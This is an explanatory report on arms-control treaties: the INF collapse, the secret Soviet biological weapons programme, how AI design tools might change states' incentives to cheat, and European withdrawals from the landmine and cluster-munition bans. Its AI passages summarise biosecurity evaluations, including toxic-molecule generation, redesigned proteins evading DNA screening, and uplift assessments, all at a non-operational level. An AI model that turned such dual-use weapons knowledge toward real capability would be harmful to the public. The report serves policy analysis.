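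Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It said that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that target rockets for missile defence tests were banned missiles. Its best argument concerned the launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania, which resembled those used to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States answered that the base lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a similar launcher on land. The test showed why Russia had worried that the launchers could be converted quickly, though it did not prove that the Romanian base had broken the treaty.

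The treaty also left out China. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 missiles and that about 95% of them would have violated the INF Treaty had China been a party. Russia was also concerned about missiles in neighbouring countries, and in 2007 Putin warned that it would be hard to stay in the treaty unless other countries joined. China had no reason to give up most of its missile force to help two countries with far more nuclear weapons.

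President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation and China. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### What each side gained

Russia gained less from the 9M729 than the risk might suggest, because its ships and bombers could already fire similar missiles at most of the same targets without breaking any treaty. But trucks are cheaper and easier to hide than warships, and they can carry missiles far from the sea. The missile also gave Russia another way to threaten the European ports and airfields that NATO would need in a war. The military may have wanted a ground-launched version of a weapon it was already building, and expected Washington to complain without acting, which is roughly what happened for several years.

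The United States gained mainly in Asia, where truck-mounted missiles on islands could threaten Chinese ships and bases. But General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, had told the Senate in 2017 that the armed forces could meet all their requirements under the treaty, since missiles on ships and aircraft could reach the same targets. The first deployment came only in April 2024, when the United States sent a launcher able to fire Tomahawks to the Philippines for an exercise.

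Russia has made more use of its freedom from the treaty. In November 2024 it fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile with multiple warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had also begun attacking with the 9M729, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that distance is right, the United States was correct that the missile violated the treaty, since its range is well beyond the 480 kilometres Russia had claimed.

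American withdrawal was an awkward punishment because it let Russia openly deploy the missile it had been accused of hiding. The United States could now build such missiles too, but few European allies wanted to host them. The simple game assumes that both sides lose when an agreement collapses, but by 2018 neither government seems to have thought it would lose much.

### Was technology really to blame?

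Defenders of these treaties point out that they worked for a long time. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and the INF Treaty thirty-one, longer than most weapons stay in service. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest system for checking American and Russian missile limits, which combined satellites, inspections and data that each side had to provide. On this view, the treaties ended because leaders stopped valuing them, and better drafting or monitoring would not have saved them.

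The INF Treaty fits this view best. It explicitly covered ground-launched cruise missiles when it was signed in 1987, so the 9M729 was a type of weapon it had anticipated. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, but American intelligence still detected the missile. China's arsenal had changed, however, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had ruined the relationship between Washington and Moscow. Greater accuracy did make conventional missiles of this range more useful, but that had been happening for decades.

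The ABM Treaty is a mixed case. Without interceptors that could hit a warhead in space, the Bush administration would have had little to test and less reason to withdraw, but Clinton had similar technology and stayed in the treaty. SALT I is the clearest example of technology eroding a limit. There was no hostile withdrawal or secret missile, the launcher cap held, and relations stayed good enough for negotiations to continue, yet the number of Soviet warheads more than doubled before the end of the 1970s.

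## The Biological Weapons Convention: the secret Soviet programme and AI design tools

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, about six weeks before SALT I, provided for no inspections. Satellites could count the missile launchers that SALT I limited, but a state could make the weapons the convention banned in what looked like a vaccine factory. When it signed, the Soviet leadership had just approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which ran in secret for about twenty years and brought no known military benefit. Scientists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make such weapons far more useful, and governments may now hear similar claims about artificial intelligence.

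### A ban that nobody checked

Parties to the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or the means to deliver them as weapons. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers agents invented after 1972. But a state may keep dangerous germs to make vaccines, so an inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would have to work out why it was there.

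President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. Diseases take days to work, sunlight and wind can ruin an attack, and an epidemic may spread back to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Biological weapons are cheaper than nuclear ones, so a ban might keep a weapon of mass destruction away from poorer countries while requiring a nuclear power to give up very little.

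Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, separate from the slower talks on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union objected at first but changed its position in 1971. The text that the superpowers then negotiated left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony by a historian of the programme. A party that suspected cheating could consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

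In terms of the compliance condition, the negotiators accepted a very low chance of detection and punishment (p) because they thought the temptation to cheat (T) was low too. Better verification would also have been hard to design because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, some of the agents are microscopic and have both peaceful and military uses. The convention therefore depended heavily on the weapons remaining unattractive.

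### The scientists' case

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, later said the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two probable reasons: most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology was backward. Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state suppressed its teaching until 1964.

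Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant chemist and ambitious Communist, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the West. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country needed modern biotechnology for biological weapons. He modelled his memorandum on a physicist's 1938 letter to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected from the programme, had heard about the memorandum from friends in the Academy but had never seen it.

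Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons. He wanted influence, and money for the research he favoured. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone to win political support.

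His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the army's biological weapons work since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. With genetic engineering, Smirnov could answer that germs altered to resist antibiotics or get past existing vaccines might achieve what natural ones could not. He could also warn that the Americans, who led the field, might do the same. In 1970 an American army journal had published an article on "ethnic weapons", which would supposedly harm only certain populations. Soviet officers probably took it for official policy, since in their own country such an article would have needed approval.

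Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of the programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed. Zilinskas puts the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971. On either date, the Soviet leaders acted on a forecast of genetic engineering, which became practical when American scientists first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972 and 1973.

It is less clear how the General Staff planned to use the weapons. The scientists lacked the clearance to know, so Zilinskas reconstructs the reasoning from their guesses and Soviet military doctrine. Contagious diseases might have killed Americans who survived a nuclear exchange, leaving the Soviet Union better placed to recover. Other agents might have disabled the defenders of ports and airfields without damaging the facilities. Many of the scientists thought the real target was China, whose army could draw on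 a far larger population. All these plans relied on surprise, because an enemy who knew about an agent could prepare for it.

Leitenberg finds that the Soviet delivery systems, spray tanks and small bombs carried by medium-range aircraft, could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. He also found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. The programme could therefore threaten Europe and China, but not most of the United States, whose supposed cheating was used to justify it.

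### Did Moscow believe that America was cheating?

The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in the early 1970s and let journalists watch. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories being converted into a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed remembered briefings in which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the American programme had continued in secret and that the Soviet Union had to match it.

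American intelligence had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's decision they used a double agent to report that the United States was still running a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

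The two leading historians have given varying accounts of how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their joint history as saying it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but they date only from 1986 onwards. Both accounts could be true if the false reports increased work on anthrax within a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

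The mistrust was probably partly sincere and partly convenient. Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had ended their offensive biological weapons programme, but did not necessarily tell the people below them. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals obtain money, and Politburo members had no independent way to check its claims.

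### Biopreparat

A secret decree of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs but reported to a new directorate of the General Staff. A second decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so Ovchinnikov also got the civilian research he wanted. The Soviet Union already had a large industry producing antibiotics and food supplements from microbes, so Biopreparat's factories did not stand out.

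Biopreparat and institutes under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health formed a network of 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* repeats an estimate of about 30,000 staff, with another 10,000 working directly for the defence ministry. These totals are uncertain, and many of the staff may have done ordinary civilian work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, put the programme's spending in 1990 at close to a billion dollars, but the official papers that could confirm or correct his figure are still classified.

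The programme also prepared for breakout in anticipation of a major war with the United States. At least seven or eight factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. In peacetime they could make harmless products or sit idle.

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents together with their delivery systems. Yet according to Leitenberg, its stockpile still consisted entirely of traditional strains. Genetic engineering had justified the programme's expansion, but after nearly twenty years none of the stored weapons used it. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever used the new weapons in war, and it could not threaten anyone with them without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

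### Sverdlovsk, Pasechnik and the admission

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The army soon closed the plant and moved its production to Kazakhstan.

The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviets repeated the story about the meat. Some American scientists found it credible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons. In 1992 Meselson visited Sverdlovsk with a team that worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant, and animals had died along the same line farther out. Scientists did not have persuasive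 evidence of an airborne release until about fifteen years after it happened. In the meantime no government had taken the case to the Security Council. The first formal complaint under that procedure came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine and failed to win the Council's support.

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 (Leitenberg's date) and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the programme. In March 1990 Britain and the United States asked the Soviet Union to end it. British and American leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. His generals were also lying to him, and he was losing control of the country.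 Bush and Thatcher kept the dispute private, presumably because they needed him for agreements on Germany and nuclear weapons.

President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its military biological sites, but its negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. Western money helped convert many of Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work, which let outsiders in, but the three main military institutes stayed closed to them. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has returned to saying that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

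### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Genetic engineering best explains why the programme grew when it did. The Soviet army had considered closing it, and a few years later it was the largest in the world. But the United States and Britain understood genetic engineering better than the Soviet Union and did not restart their programmes, so the new capability cannot have been enough by itself. The Soviet system had a general whose career depended on germ weapons, scientists who could get money most easily by promising weapons, and a Politburo that usually left military questions to the military. An American president who wanted such a programme would have had to hide it from Congress and the press for decades.

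Mistrust probably made the proposal harder to oppose. An officer who doubted that the Americans were cheating had no evidence to offer, and if he was wrong, his country might face a disease it could not treat. Still, the Soviet programme was forty years old by then, and its supporters had wanted to expand it before the treaty existed.

Weak verification let the Soviet leaders sign the convention while expanding the programme. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for their decision. Inspectors might have discouraged a network of 50 sites but missed a smaller one. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had much wider access than any normal treaty would give them, yet Iraq took four years to admit to making biological weapons. The Sverdlovsk case also suggests that detection alone would not have stopped the Soviet programme, which ran for another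 decade or more even though the United States suspected a violation within a year.

Soviet leaders believed biological weapons were highly valuable, and this belief damaged the convention as much as it would have if it had been correct. They never had to test it in war, and the people best qualified to judge it were asking them for money.

### What AI might change for a state

AI biological design tools propose new proteins or predict what a genetic change will do, and related programs do the same for chemicals. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, can explain research and help plan it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) warns that such systems shorten work that once required years of specialised training and expensive laboratories.

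Much of the public debate about AI and biological or chemical weapons concerns amateurs and terrorists. A government that wants such weapons can already hire trained people and build laboratories, and several have done so. AI would weaken the bans among states if it made leaders expect weapons worth the risk of getting caught, as genetic engineering did with Soviet leaders. They might expect new agents, untraceable attacks, or better protection for their own side.

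The best-known evidence on new agents concerns chemistry. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina of a small American drug company and three colleagues, describes an experiment in which the company's software searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 candidates, including VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents, and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic still. The researchers made none of them. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and it does not show that anyone could produce the substance, store it or spread it effectively. The software has improved since then, but these practical problems remain.

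Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in September 2025 that AI had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of them worked. These viruses are harmless to people and among the simplest known. Designing a virus that spreads predictably among humans would be much harder, and a weapons programme would have no safe way to test whether it had succeeded.

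The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, like the biological one, bans weapons by their purpose. The ban therefore covers new agents too, and nobody could repeat the German argument about gas cylinders at Ypres. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague mainly check factories that handle listed chemicals, so an unlisted poison could escape their routine checks.

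States did not need AI to find such poisons. In the 1970s and 1980s Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, which were not on the convention's lists. Members added them only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the type of agent in just over a week, partly because a Russian chemist had revealed the programme in the 1990s and foreign laboratories already knew of the poison. The finding pointed investigators towards Russia, which denied responsibility.

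An agent designed by AI might not resemble any country's earlier work, so it could be harder to trace. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a digest of recent work on biosecurity, includes a warning that AI might design agents that existing attribution methods would miss. It also lists a company that says its AI can recognise engineered germs. Either claim could be right, but investigators also use evidence that redesigning a germ would not hide, such as intercepted messages, travel records and witnesses.

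AI could matter more if it reduced the number of people a secret programme needs. Insiders such as Pasechnik and the Novichok chemist revealed what satellites had not detected. A programme with 50 employees has far fewer potential defectors than one with 30,000, and probably needs fewer buildings. This is still speculation, because design is only one part of making a weapon and AI does little to help with production and testing.

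Better medicine could either increase or reduce the appeal of biological weapons. Fear of infecting one's own troops has always made them unattractive, but a state that could quickly design a vaccine for its soldiers might fear this less. If its enemies could respond just as quickly, the weapons would lose value. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological…*, which summarises a Washington Post article of August 2026, describes American defence specialists using AI to examine billions of possible changes to antibodies. The convention allows such work, but a suspicious rival may still see it as preparation for an attack, much as Smirnov saw American biology.

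### What the tests of AI have measured

Companies that sell custom-made DNA compare orders with the genes of dangerous organisms. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, tested whether this screening software would detect harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on computers, and the software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, it caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to keep working. The finding is important for stopping private buyers but matters much less for a state, which can make its own DNA.

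In February 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use language models from mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. They spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks like those needed to work with viruses. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later studied the conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

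The trial is reassuring about beginners using the models of that time, but it provides very little evidence about governments. A state's scientists already know how to do the laboratory work and can recognise bad advice. They would use AI to choose among designs or interpret results, which the trial did not test, and they could use newer models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addressed the question more directly in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a group that could include states. It also concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and "uplift" could mean saving experts some time rather than giving them a weapon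 they could not otherwise build. The safeguards might not restrain a state for long, since it could steal a model or train its own.

Even people who can see the requests made to an AI system have trouble judging their purpose. According to Vesti.bg's *Новата опасност*, a Bulgarian version of a Deutsche Welle report, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked many attempts to use AI for research that might have contributed to biological weapons. The company acknowledged that the same research could serve medicine.

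None of these results shows that AI has given states a better biological or chemical weapon. But Ovchinnikov had no proof of a better weapon in 1971 either, and a laboratory director today would have more to show a sceptical general than he did.

### AI as an aid to verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new AI system for checking compliance that "everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because in 2001 the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have given the convention inspectors. American officials said at the time that inspections would not catch cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised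 the convention's members to worry less about the details of the proposal and use the political opening.

The United States has been slow to provide details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a long-time observer of the convention, reports that the United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the members' meetings in December 2025 and held a lunchtime event instead. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end without connecting it to AI. The administration had also cut the White House biosecurity staff, which had numbered about 30 under President Biden. By August 2026 it was relying on a handful of people, according to UNN.

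AI could help analysts read scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, but because violations are rare, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose the world has 10,000 legitimate laboratories and five secret weapons sites, and an AI system correctly classifies 99% of each. It would flag about 100 legitimate laboratories and all or nearly all of the weapons sites, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. Someone would have to visit every flagged site to find the real violations, but the convention has no inspectors and gives nobody a right of entry. Governments would also argue about who had trained the system and on what data. Russia, for example, is unlikely to accept an American system's findings about its closed military institutes.

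*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons as disconnected from reality. Recent talks under the convention partly support this view. In 2022 the convention's members created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and the group's seven subjects included verification and scientific change. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group's December 2025 session failed to adopt a final report. The members' annual meeting, due the following week, lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda.

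Two more sessions in 2026 produced further drafts but no agreement. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports progress in August on a body to review new science for the members, who still disagreed over how far a state may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. The United Nations' *Session Program* schedules the group's last five days for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Even if members agree to create the scientific body, it would advise them about AI but would not inspect anyone.

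The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a better starting point because it has its own inspectors and laboratories, and its members must declare relevant factories and chemicals. By 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all stockpiles its members had declared. It held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and later formed a temporary group of scientists to study the technology's risks and its uses for the treaty. If AI found something odd in a factory's declaration, the OPCW could send inspectors, though its members have never used their right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site.

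## The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions

The five European states that left the ban on anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and 2026 did so openly, giving formal notice and waiting for it to run out, whereas the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention in secret while insisting that it complied. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the five states more afraid of attack, and they believed the war showed that mines could help to stop one. They were not responding to a new invention, since armies have used such mines for more than a century.

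### Two bans negotiated without the objectors

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 covers mines designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer them, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they may not attach reservations. The convention does not cover mines aimed at vehicles, or charges that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing the enemy.

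The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of weapons that open in the air and scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The convention exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten bombs, but only if each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, can find a single target, and has electronics that destroy or disable it if it fails to explode.

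Both treaties came out of frustration with the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 they agreed only that anti-personnel mines must be detectable, and that those outside fenced and guarded fields must self-destruct. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, hosted 50 states at a conference in Ottawa and invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, which 122 countries did.

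Norway and other governments repeated the method for cluster munitions in 2007, in what became known as the Oslo process. According to Wan and colleagues, it differed from the CCW in four ways: states committed to the goal before they negotiated, they set a two-year deadline, they could vote, and campaign groups took part. Some governments and campaigners would like to use the same method for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

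Leaving out the objectors meant that they did not join. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) reports that the mine ban has 162 parties and that the 35 states outside it include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. The United States argued that it still needed mines to defend South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Russia, the country whose restraint mattered most to Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, had never accepted the ban.

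Neither treaty has a permanent body of inspectors. Parties report on their own compliance, and researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and its sister coalition on cluster munitions collect the evidence in yearly *Monitor* reports. Their counts are the best available, but they campaign against these weapons, so their views on whether the weapons are useful deserve more caution.

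### Stockpiles and casualties

Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, and 32 parties have finished clearing their land, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Greece and Ukraine still hold mines many years after their deadlines to destroy them. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they reported, which Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) puts at 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million small bombs.

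No party to the cluster munitions treaty is known to have used the weapons since 2008. This may be partly because the states most likely to use them stayed out. But that cannot fully explain why many parties paid to destroy cluster munitions they had bought and stored for decades, or why, according to UN News (2025), 18 countries have stopped making them.

The *Landmine Monitor* recorded more than 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The yearly total later rose to 7,093 in 2020, then fell to about 4,700 in 2022. It has increased every year since, to at least 6,929 in 2025. Civilians made up at least 84% of the 2025 casualties whose status was known. Half of that year's casualties occurred in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party.

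These totals are a poor measure of the mine ban by itself because they also include people hurt by homemade mines, vehicle mines and unexploded shells. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that factory-made anti-personnel mines alone killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) puts the increase from the year before at nearly 240%.

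### Six withdrawals in a year

Lithuania was the first state to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 after six months' notice, according to Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine ban treaty, and Finland's government followed in April.

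| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The dates when states gave notice of withdrawal from the mine ban come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and the dates when the withdrawals took effect come from Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025).

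Brussels Signal's *Lithuania officially pulls out of international convention banning cluster bombs* (2025) reports that Lithuania said it was leaving the treaty because it needed every available means of deterrence and Russia had used cluster munitions in Ukraine. In March 2025, the four defence ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces should be free to choose whatever weapons might help defend the region. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that his country faced no immediate military threat but that Russia was a long-term danger to Europe.

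The ministers were therefore asking more for the option to use mines than for a weapon they needed immediately. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that his country had no plans to acquire them. The convention's withdrawal clause helps explain this position. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the clause also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early, because it cannot lawfully leave once the war has started.

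### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, which ratified the mine ban in 2005, waited too long to withdraw. Its forces needed mines after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but President Zelensky did not approve a decision to withdraw until June 2025, and under the convention this could not take effect until the war was over. So in July Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention while it fought Russia.

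Ukraine argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined the landmine treaty in peacetime. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's massive use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", because Russia had never accepted the ban. General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the treaty still requires of them.

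It is hard to argue that war is an unforeseen change of circumstances for a treaty about weapons. The parties promised not to use mines "under any circumstances" and wrote a special rule for a state that wants to leave during a war. That rule would have no purpose if such a state could simply suspend the treaty instead. Ukraine also cannot cite Russia's conduct as a breach of the convention, because Russia is not a party. Human Rights Watch therefore considers Ukraine still fully bound, and several states have filed objections with the UN.

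The objectors seem to have the better legal argument, although the result is harsh for Ukraine. The suspension also came after the conduct it was meant to excuse. Ukraine had asked the United States for anti-personnel mines and received them in late 2024, at least six months before it notified the UN of the suspension. It has since made its own, including 3D-printed mines and mines for drones to drop.

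### What followed by late 2026

Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), which summarises the latest *Landmine Monitor*. That is more than a quarter of the number that all the parties together have destroyed. Production is expected to begin as early as the end of 2026, according to the *Monitor*, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Polish officials have also talked of laying mines along the country's borders and exporting them to allies.

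Finland intends to start producing one million mines in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012. Lithuania has discussed joint production with Poland and Ukraine, and Latvia hopes to use EU money to buy mines, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026). But the *Monitor* names none of the five among the states that laid anti-personnel mines over the past year.

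The five governments still belong to the CCW and its 1996 agreement on mines, which requires them to record where they lay mines and to fence off and guard any field of long-lasting ones. If they comply, their minefields should be less dangerous to civilians than Russia's in Ukraine, though fences and accurate maps are hard to maintain on a battlefield.

No other state had left the mine ban by late November 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed, and Lebanon joined. Lithuania is still the only country to have left the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, which belongs to neither treaty, has moved further from both. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against it. The Trump administration also reversed earlier limits on American use of landmines. Researchers found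 signs in photographs and videos that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines from the air in Iran in March 2026.

Other parties to the mine ban mostly responded with statements. At least 22 expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, as did the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates. ICBL-CMC called the public reaction of governments and others "relatively muted". A stronger response would have been difficult, because the five departing states had broken no rule by leaving and many of the remaining parties were their NATO allies.

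### What drones did for the mine

A minefield seldom stops an army by itself. Its main use is to slow attackers down and push them into a few cleared lanes, where the defender can shell them. This happened to Ukraine in the summer of 2023, when its offensive in the south stalled in Russian minefields. General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander, wrote that November that the mined belt was 15 to 20 kilometres deep in some places. The Russians used drones to watch it, find the teams that were clearing paths and direct fire at them. When the Ukrainians got through, the Russians quickly laid new mines behind them by rocket.

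This is the best evidence that new technology made an old weapon more valuable. A mine stays where it is laid, but a drone crew can see who has stopped beside it. Small drones can also lay mines. Aircraft and rockets have scattered mines for decades, but a cheap drone can put a few on a particular path without a soldier going near it. Human Rights Watch found that Russian forces had adapted commercial drones to do this around the city of Kherson.

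American legislators said in March 2023 that Ukraine wanted American cluster bombs partly so that its drones could drop the small bombs inside them one at a time onto vehicles. But when the United States began sending cluster shells that summer, President Biden said it was because Ukraine was running out of ammunition.

It is less clear how much of this supports leaving the Ottawa Convention. The mines that disabled Ukrainian tanks in 2023 were mostly vehicle mines, which the convention allows. Anti-personnel mines stop soldiers from removing the vehicle mines by hand, and they slow infantry. They may have become more useful against infantry as the war went on, because drones made armoured vehicles so vulnerable that both armies increasingly attacked in small groups on foot. Finland's 1,340-kilometre border with Russia is also too long for soldiers to watch easily, and a buried mine needs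 no crew, battery or radio signal.

Critics think mines add little. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the ICBL, argues that the withdrawing governments mainly want to show voters that they are doing something, and should invest in advanced equipment instead. She says the war in Ukraine is now all about drones, and mines offer no protection against them. This is true but does not fully address the military argument, since the defender would use mines against infantry. A stronger objection is that drones can now attack infantry too, so a defender with enough drones may gain little by adding mines.

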